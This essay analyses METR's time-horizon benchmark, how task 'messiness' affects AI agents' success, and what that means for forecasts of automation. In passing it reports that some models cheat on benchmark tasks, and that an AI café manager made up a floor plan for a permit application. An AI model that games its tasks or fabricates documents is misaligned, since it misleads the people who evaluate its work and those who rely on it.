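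But equal gains in percentage points can represent unequal progress. Suppose success rose from 30% to 70% on the cleaner tasks and from 5% to 45% on the messier ones. The odds of success would have grown about 5.4-fold on the cleaner tasks, from 3:7 to 7:3, and about 15.5-fold on the messier ones, from 1:19 to 9:11. If the slope in the horizon formula stayed at 0.86, the horizon would have grown about 7-fold on the cleaner tasks and 24-fold on the messier ones.

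The comparison depends on the starting points. If success on the cleaner tasks had gone from 55% to 95%, the odds would also have risen about 15.5 times, so progress would have been equal. If it had gone from 58% to 98%, progress would have been faster on the cleaner tasks. The matching 40-point gains are therefore good evidence against a plateau on the messier tasks, but they don't show that the two horizons grew at the same rate.

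The comparison also covers less than two and a half years, because the older models in METR's data scored zero on the messier half. That half is messier only relative to the rest of METR's suite. No task scored above 8, so agents could have made steady progress on the messier half while making much less on work that would score 12.

### Weaknesses of the score

Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. This makes the link between messiness and failure look stronger than it would if they had chosen the factors without observing any models. They also expect the score to work less well for models released long before or after their analysis, since those models may have different weaknesses.

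The correction for length is imperfect too. METR's suite has so few short, messy tasks that the regression can't easily distinguish the effect of messiness from an error in the predictions for long tasks. Such errors are likely, because a task's recorded length comes only from people who finished it. If one baseliner succeeds in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records the task as four hours long. Baseliners often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues think the recorded lengths for these may be too short. If more people fail at messier tasks, some of the apparent effect of messiness comes from underestimated lengths.

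Each factor adds one point, however much it matters. A request so vague that nobody could know what the client wants might get only one point, for unclear scoring. A rule that limits the agent to ten guesses could get three, because guesses are a limited resource, the agent can't reset the count, and wasted guesses may permanently lower its score. Two tasks with the same messiness score can therefore be hard for different reasons.

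One practical reason to use equal weights is that METR had only about a hundred tasks. Estimating each weight separately would have left about six tasks per weight, and many of the estimates would have been mostly noise.

Many of the factors also hardly appear in METR's suite. A program scores every task, few tasks limit an important resource, very few punish a single mistake, and the surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them. No task requires the agent to work with people or other agents, although a few involve writing code that can withstand an adversary. The slope of −0.081 must therefore come mainly from the factors that vary between tasks, such as whether the agent has to seek out information. It doesn't measure how much a messy negotiation or an absent colleague would lower an agent's performance. Anyone who applies it to such work is assuming that coordination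 lowers performance about as much as the factors METR could observe.

People also disagree about what messiness is. In the AXRP interview, Rein called subjectivity the biggest challenge for a measure like this. One of his colleagues would rate none of METR's tasks as messy, which would mean that METR compared clean tasks with slightly less clean ones. The colleague's reason is that the tasks all have algorithmic scoring and specify what the agent should do, while much of the difficulty in real work is figuring out what to do.

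### A task with scrambled file names

One way to avoid the problems of scoring different tasks is to make a single task messier. Kwa and colleagues did this with a task in which the solver searches a collection of folders for a fact in a research report. In the original version, the solver is asked how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". In the messier version, the solver is told only that the answer is in one of the files. The folders have random numbers for names, and the files have useless names such as "final" or "my_file".

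The change made the task much harder for people, whose average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. But o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the usual slope, the formula predicts that its success rate would fall from about 60% to 43%. The excess success rate therefore rose from about −26 points to +7.

The transcripts suggest why. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. When it had no name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly and found the right one more often. So the change meant to add mess also removed a misleading clue. A person who fails to find an "AR report" will probably notice the "ARA report" in the same folder and open it.

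Chance may explain some of the improvement. Kwa and colleagues made about a hundred runs in total. If they divided them evenly between the two versions, the 16-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. It is much less likely that success actually fell by the 17 points the formula predicts.

The two versions would score almost the same on the sixteen factors, even though one takes people more than twice as long. Both require information seeking, and a careful rater could easily give them the same score, though the scrambled names might add one point as a novel situation.

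When mess slows people down, the recorded length of the task goes up, so the predicted success rate goes down before the messiness score is considered. The regression slope therefore measures only how much worse AI does on messy tasks than their extra length would predict. If adding mess to a task doubles the time people need and also lowers the excess success rate, the total drop in an agent's success rate is the sum of the two effects.

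### A search for other factors

In June 2026, a researcher looked for properties of METR's tasks that could explain why newer models do unexpectedly well on some and badly on others. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each task's environment with the same tools as an agent and mark about 25 factors as present or absent. The researcher then compared these ratings with excess success rates, calculated using the difference definition and averaged across two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

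Most of the factors describe what might make a task easy for AI, such as whether the agent can easily check its score, whether it can recover from mistakes, whether the task resembles those developers use for training, and whether a team could divide up the work. Some factors combine simpler ones, including one that tested Greenblatt's idea that AI does best on work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

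The researcher found almost no clear effects. The three factors named as most promising before the full analysis all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Among a larger set of factors, also chosen in advance, only one was significant in the expected direction. That factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures. One such result is weak evidence, because testing 25 unrelated factors at the usual 5% level gives a 72% chance of at least one false positive. The researcher widened the margins of error to allow for this.

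The researcher blames the null result mainly on the data and the method:

- METR's tasks are too alike. They are all software-related tasks that a program can score, and the differences between easy and hard kinds of work may be much larger elsewhere.
- Some factors were vague, and a yes-or-no mark is crude. The researcher checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's ratings, and GPT-5.4 never saw a model solution, which might have helped it judge how much original thinking a task needs.
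- The success rates contain errors. A model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and some tasks depend on websites that have changed since people did them.
- Several factors may matter and overlap in complicated ways, so that none stands out alone.

The predictions from length are another possible source of error, and METR (2026) has since quantified some of it. Its newer suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The tasks vary in topic and messiness, so a model's horizon depends heavily on which kinds are common at each length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. If a model's horizon fell from 100 to 65 minutes and the slope stayed the same, its predicted success on a one-hour task would drop from 61% to 52%. That drop is larger than the change METR found for one point of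 messiness.

The null result is consistent with the 2025 regression, because sixteen weak factors can together predict fairly well even if none is detectable alone. If the factors are independent and equally common, and each has the same correlation r with excess success, their total has a correlation of r√16, or 4r. An R² of 0.25 requires a correlation of magnitude 0.5, so each factor would need only 0.125. In a sample of 100 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so someone testing the factors one at a time could easily miss all of them.

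It is also possible that the weaknesses METR noticed in early 2025 have faded, as Kwa and colleagues warned they might. The June study can't settle this because it used different factors and tested them mostly one by one. A more direct test would be to add up each task's marks on METR's original sixteen factors and compare the totals with the newer models' results.

The researcher still believes that AI systems are much better at some kinds of software task than others. The researcher's best guess is that the systems do well when a task resembles their training or lets them improve their work bit by bit, and badly when it calls for a new approach. But this comes from reading transcripts, and the ratings didn't confirm it.

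### Whether the messier half should be the headline

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR emphasised the wrong result. METR lists ways its tasks are unrealistic, and it designed the messiness factors to capture some of the differences from hard real-world tasks. Witkin notes that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. He thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main finding, since these tasks are more realistic, and adds that the benchmark would have had much less influence if METR had publicised it that way.

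Witkin is right that readers should see the result for messier tasks alongside the headline figure. A horizon that averages over clean and slightly messy tasks can easily make agents seem ready for ordinary work. But the 30% ceiling reflects length as well as messiness, because the messier half also contains more long tasks. On the shorter messy tasks, success rose by about 40 points, so it must have reached at least 40% by May 2025. An overall success rate also depends on how many long tasks the designers included. A separate horizon for the messier tasks would be a better headline, though METR may have too few short, messy tasks to estimate one well.

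The messier half is not very realistic either. Its tasks are still scored automatically and involve no colleagues, and its highest messiness score is below the range METR gave for a research paper. The 30% figure is therefore probably too high for the messiest real work of similar length. It is also out of date, since METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out.

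Witkin considers the lack of realism a smaller problem than the way METR measured human times. He objects that METR recruited baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work. METR offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Witkin also cites the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times as evidence that the human times are inflated.

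Some of the tasks or their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. If the public tasks tend to be cleaner, memorised solutions could account for part of the performance gap between clean and messy tasks.

Readers of Transformer, which published the piece, disagreed about what to conclude from the graph. One replied that it clearly contains some information, so the right amount to learn from it can't be zero, and asked Witkin for specific predictions about where its results would fail to generalise. Witkin answered that he does recommend zero, because the graph is too noisy to show anything beyond the fact that AI is improving at software engineering. Another reader argued that the exact task lengths hardly matter if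 the growth is exponential, since a constant error would shift the line without changing its slope. Witkin addresses this in his article. He thinks the errors differ between tasks, and that the long tasks in particular might turn out much shorter if people with the right expertise did them, which would make the growth look slower.

One of the horizon paper's main authors accepts part of the criticism but still believes in the core results. In the January note from METR, the author wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

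Giving no weight to METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks seems too strong, even if the human times are wrong. The finding compares tasks within one suite, so it can still hold if the error in the human times is uniform. It would be in doubt only if the errors were systematically different for messy tasks, which is possible but would need its own evidence. The same reasoning applies to the 40-point gains, which are gains in success rate on tasks that METR sorted by messiness. The human times matter there only for deciding which tasks take less than an hour.

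### Fields other than software

The first reader also cited a METR follow-up that estimated horizons in other fields. Rein said in the AXRP interview that horizons on question-answering benchmarks grew at a similar rate to those on METR's own tasks and were even similar in length. Horizons for self-driving seemed to grow more slowly. On OSWorld, where an agent clicks through ordinary computer programs, the horizon grew at a similar rate but was only a couple of minutes long, which Rein found puzzling.

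Witkin replied that these benchmarks have many of the same faults, including that annotators guessed the task times and that developers train their models for the tests. Rein agrees that the time estimates were rougher than METR's. The follow-up sorted tasks by field, so it can't show how much of the difference between fields comes from messiness. For example, clicking through a program isn't obviously messier than writing one. Rein attributes the difference to models being relatively weak at tasks that involve more than text.

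The Remote Labor Index raises the same difficulty. Its freelance projects would score about 5 by METR's definitions, because they are real jobs, people judge the results, clients expect more than the brief states, and the agent doesn't know exactly how its work will be judged and has no ready-made way to check it. That score is within the range of METR's software tasks, yet the best agent at launch completed only 2.5% of the projects. Part of the reason was weak 3D modelling, which none of the sixteen factors covers. A messiness score can therefore help compare tasks within a field where agents have the basic skills, but it can't replace testing those skills in a new field.

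Rein's best guess was that METR will keep using time horizons and adjust them with weights or multipliers for other properties of tasks. To choose those weights, researchers will need many pairs of tasks that differ in only one factor, like the two versions of the file search. One pair isn't enough, since the first one they tried gave the opposite of the result they expected.

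## What messiness implies for forecasts of automation

Forecasts of automation often extend a trend measured on clean tasks, such as the growth of METR's time horizon. Messiness is one of the main reasons to expect automation to take longer than these forecasts suggest. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecasts extrapolate from clean tasks.
2. Jobs consist largely of messy tasks.
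3. AI systems succeed less often at messy tasks than at clean tasks of the same length.
4. AI will therefore automate jobs later than the trend suggests.

The conclusion follows if forecasters haven't already allowed for the difference between contest problems and real work, but it doesn't establish whether the delay in automation is a few months or many years.

### How well the premises hold up

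In METR's best-known projection, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend on their own clean tasks and estimated that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, it could happen in 2027 or even late 2026. But they don't present this as a forecast of automation. Their margins of error leave out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether it applies to real work, which they consider the main sources of uncertainty.

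Other forecasters try to predict something closer to real work. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group uses METR's horizons as an input, but no score on METR's tasks guarantees that a company would make that choice. The forecasters therefore have to allow for a gap between benchmarks and real work, for example by requiring a much longer horizon than the work seems to need. Such a forecast accounts for messiness, though critics can argue that the allowance is too small.

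The claim that jobs are largely messy rests more on examples than on measurements. In an Epoch AI essay written when the best AI system had a horizon of about an hour, the author asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less time than that. The author went through some emails from the previous year. In two cases, the reply was easy to write but depended on context that an AI system would have lacked. One email was about a possible job, and the system would have had no information about whether the author was interested or free to talk. The other followed up on a conversation that the system had no access to.

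In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) argues that much of an AI researcher's job is already within reach of AI. He points out that many of the tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person a few hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. This comparison accounts for the length of tasks but not their messiness. Launching an experiment is messier if the researcher must first work out what to measure and which data to use.

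There is evidence that AI systems do worse on messy tasks, but messiness may be only part of why a one-hour time horizon didn't lead firms to automate most one-hour tasks. Epoch AI gives two other reasons. First, a horizon measured in one field is a poor guide to horizons in others. A similar analysis based on chess would have suggested that computers in the early 1990s could do tasks lasting hours or days. Second, employers often need much higher reliability than the 50% success rate used to define the horizon. Extending METR's curve to 99% success cuts a one-hour horizon to less than a minute, although METR has too little data to measure reliability that high.

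In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, of tasks at the 50% horizon, AI systems complete about a third every time, another third sometimes, and the rest never. Repeated attempts don't help with the last group, so a firm still needs people for those tasks.

### A constant gap or slower growth

The length of the delay depends mainly on whether the gap between clean and messy tasks stays constant or grows. If a system's horizon is now h and horizons double every D months, the time until they reach a target H is

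T = D × log₂(H/h)

If the horizon on messy tasks is g times shorter but still doubles every D months, it reaches the target D × log₂ g months later. If it takes k times as long to double, the whole wait becomes k times as long.

Kwa and colleagues' example shows that doubling the doubling time delays a forecast more than halving the starting horizon. It starts with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 218 days. A one-month horizon is about 257 times longer, or eight doublings, so AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years, because each of the eight doublings would take twice as long.

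According to Wiblin, horizons have recently doubled about every four months. The table shows how much delay a constant gap causes at that doubling time and at METR's older one of seven months. These delays are simple calculations from the doubling times and aren't meant as forecasts.

| Horizon on messy tasks | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
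| 3 times shorter | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 times shorter | 13 months | 23 months |
| 20 times shorter | 17 months | 30 months |
| 100 times shorter | 27 months | 47 months |

A tenfold gap makes AI much less useful at any given time, but at the faster rate it delays progress by only about a year. Forecasts can change by more than that in a few months. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for its software milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newer METR measurements.

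Messiness delays automation much more if it slows the horizon's growth than if it only makes the horizon shorter. A 12-hour horizon on clean tasks that doubles every four months will reach one month in about 15 months. A horizon on messy tasks that starts ten times shorter but doubles at the same rate will take about 28 months. If the messy-task horizon doubles every eight months instead, it will take 57 months, or nearly five years. In that case, the gap will have grown from 10-fold to about 37-fold by the time the clean-task horizon reaches a month.

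The gap could also shrink as tasks get longer. In METR's pull-request experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, but the difference in minutes varied much less, from 64 to 93 across the four tasks that both groups attempted. If getting to know a project takes a roughly fixed amount of time, it matters much less for a month's work than for a five-minute fix. Longer tasks probably require more context, though, and four short tasks aren't enough to estimate how much more.

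### Evidence on how fast messy work is improving

Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is improving more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones. Wiblin considers the question one of the most important for predicting AI's effects on society. He notes that the two kinds of task are so different that it isn't clear what it would mean for AI to improve 20% on one and 10% on the other.

Some results are consistent with a constant gap. METR found similar gains on the cleaner and messier halves of its tasks. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to about 16% in nine months, so the odds of success grew about sevenfold. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, a horizon that doubled every four months would have raised the odds about fourfold in that time. This comparison gives no sign of slower growth on the freelance projects, though it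 is rough because the newer agents had better tools and success didn't depend on project length.

Other results suggest that the gap is growing. METR has weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code is rising more slowly than test scores. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that AI systems' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents. By judgement he means making sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious. He suggests that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from further training in the particular field. He guesses that pretraining improves 2 to 3 times more slowly than AI as a whole.

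If horizons on messy work doubled every 10 months instead of every 4, the gap would widen about 3.5-fold in a year. Yet Greenblatt also thinks the gap between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal tasks, a factor of 2 or 3, isn't growing rapidly. Both could be right if agents make up for poor judgement with extra work. In his own research projects, he often compensated for bad choices by having the agents do everything more thoroughly. Despite his concerns about judgement, he roughly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

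OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on coding agents doing real work at the company. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and reports that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He reads OpenAI's results on research tasks as flat. According to a later Noahpinion post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's view is that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process.

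A growth rate is hard to infer from these data because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. The success rate could also rise because researchers have learned which tasks to avoid and how to write clearer instructions. OpenAI grouped the tasks by length rather than messiness and left out those with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed some of the messiest.

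Over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range. If agents completed 60% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. They might have completed some of the tasks where people helped anyway, but a time horizon based on the overall success rate would overstate what agents can do alone.

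Wiblin contrasts GDPval, whose tasks are well specified, with a test at the messy end of the range. In September 2025, human experts preferred the professional's work on GDPval to the AI's about half the time. By July 2026, AI graders preferred it to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The graders differ, but the improvement is probably real.

In one example of messy work, Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The manager arranged electricity and broadband, but also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés run by people fail too, and there was no earlier AI-run café for comparison, so this result doesn't show how fast AI is improving at such work.

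The growth rate on clean tasks is also in dispute. If Witkin is right that the human times are most inflated for long tasks, growth has been slower than it looks. Suppose METR measures a rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every 4 months. If specialists would need only 30 minutes and 4 hours for the same tasks, the horizon doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months.

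But errors in the times for short tasks could have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseliners' attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead inflates short times by a larger proportion than long ones, horizons have grown faster than METR estimated. Deciding which error is larger would require more accurate measurements of how long the tasks take people.

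### Training AI on messy work

If AI improves more slowly on messy work, the difference may not last, because developers can train models on such work too. They can build simulated workplaces with scattered files and unclear requests, and use rubrics to reward good results. Agents have already improved quickly on such tests, and developers have trained smaller models to ask better questions.

It is less clear how far such training carries over to other work. Greenblatt thinks judgement doesn't currently transfer well between fields, so developers may need separate training material for law, architecture and café management. They also have to make sure each simulation rewards the right behaviour, which he says isn't easy to verify. He doesn't know how much harm flawed simulations do.

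Slow results are another obstacle. A coding agent that runs a test every minute gets more than 500,000 results in a year, while an agent running a shop that closes its accounts every month gets 12. A simulation can run a year of trading in an afternoon, but the simulated customers behave as the designers assumed they would.

Developers might not need much messy training material if practice on easily checked tasks also improves performance on messy ones. Wiblin says the size of this effect is still unknown outside the AI companies. If it is large, training on code and mathematics might be enough to bring AI up to human level on messy work. If it is small, AI could become far better than people at programming and still be mediocre at running a small business.

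### Turning messy work into well-posed tasks

Firms can also make the work itself less messy. Epoch AI notes that automation has historically required a lot of reorganisation. In the sales report example, the firm could give its files standard names, record every change to the territories, write down the finance director's preferred layout, and have a program compare the regional totals with the invoices. The next quarterly report would then be much closer to a well-posed task.

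Someone who knows the work has to do the structuring that Simon described. The analyst knows where errors usually arise, but only the finance director can decide which corrections need a note, and only a manager can make the regional teams record their changes. They have to do this structuring again when the business changes in a way they didn't foresee.

A simple calculation shows when it is worth preparing a single task for an AI system. Let t be the time a person would need to do the task herself, s the time she needs to write the instructions, r the time she needs to review the result, and p the chance that the result is usable. If she has to do the task herself whenever the AI fails, delegating it saves time on average when

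s + r < p × t

If an AI system has a 50% chance of completing a five-minute fix, delegating it saves time on average only if instructions and review take less than 2.5 minutes (p × t). METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes for review alone. For a four-hour task at the same odds, the limit is two hours. Rewriting work therefore becomes more attractive as AI systems manage longer tasks, provided that the time needed for instructions and review grows more slowly than the tasks.

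Preparing a large project for agents can take very little time compared with the work it saves. Greenblatt spent an hour or two on guidance for his software projects, which was at most about 0.4% of the working time he thinks the agents saved. But progress on those projects was easy to check, so he didn't have to settle every detail in advance.

Other work would be hard to reorganize so that AI could do it. Epoch AI points out that to automate email fully, a firm would have to give the AI system access to people's schedules, which is easy, and to what they say to one another in person, which might require regularly recording conversations. Recording raises privacy and security problems, and people would have to accept it for much of the day. The system would also need information about which opportunities each person wants and how they like to communicate.

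OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. But people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI doesn't expect research to speed up as much as these figures might suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

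Suppose writing and running code takes up 40% of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, she would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. To make her ten times as fast, AI would have to take over 90% of her work, probably including much of the messy part. Messiness can therefore delay the automation of whole jobs for years while AI takes over a growing share of the hours within them.

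Partial automation could still bring full automation closer if it speeds up AI research. According to Noahpinion, METR guesses in a report on Anthropic, based partly on unpublished data, that AI is responsible for most, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration in the company's progress. If faster progress shortened the doubling time from four months to two, a constant tenfold gap would cause a delay of about 7 months instead of 13.
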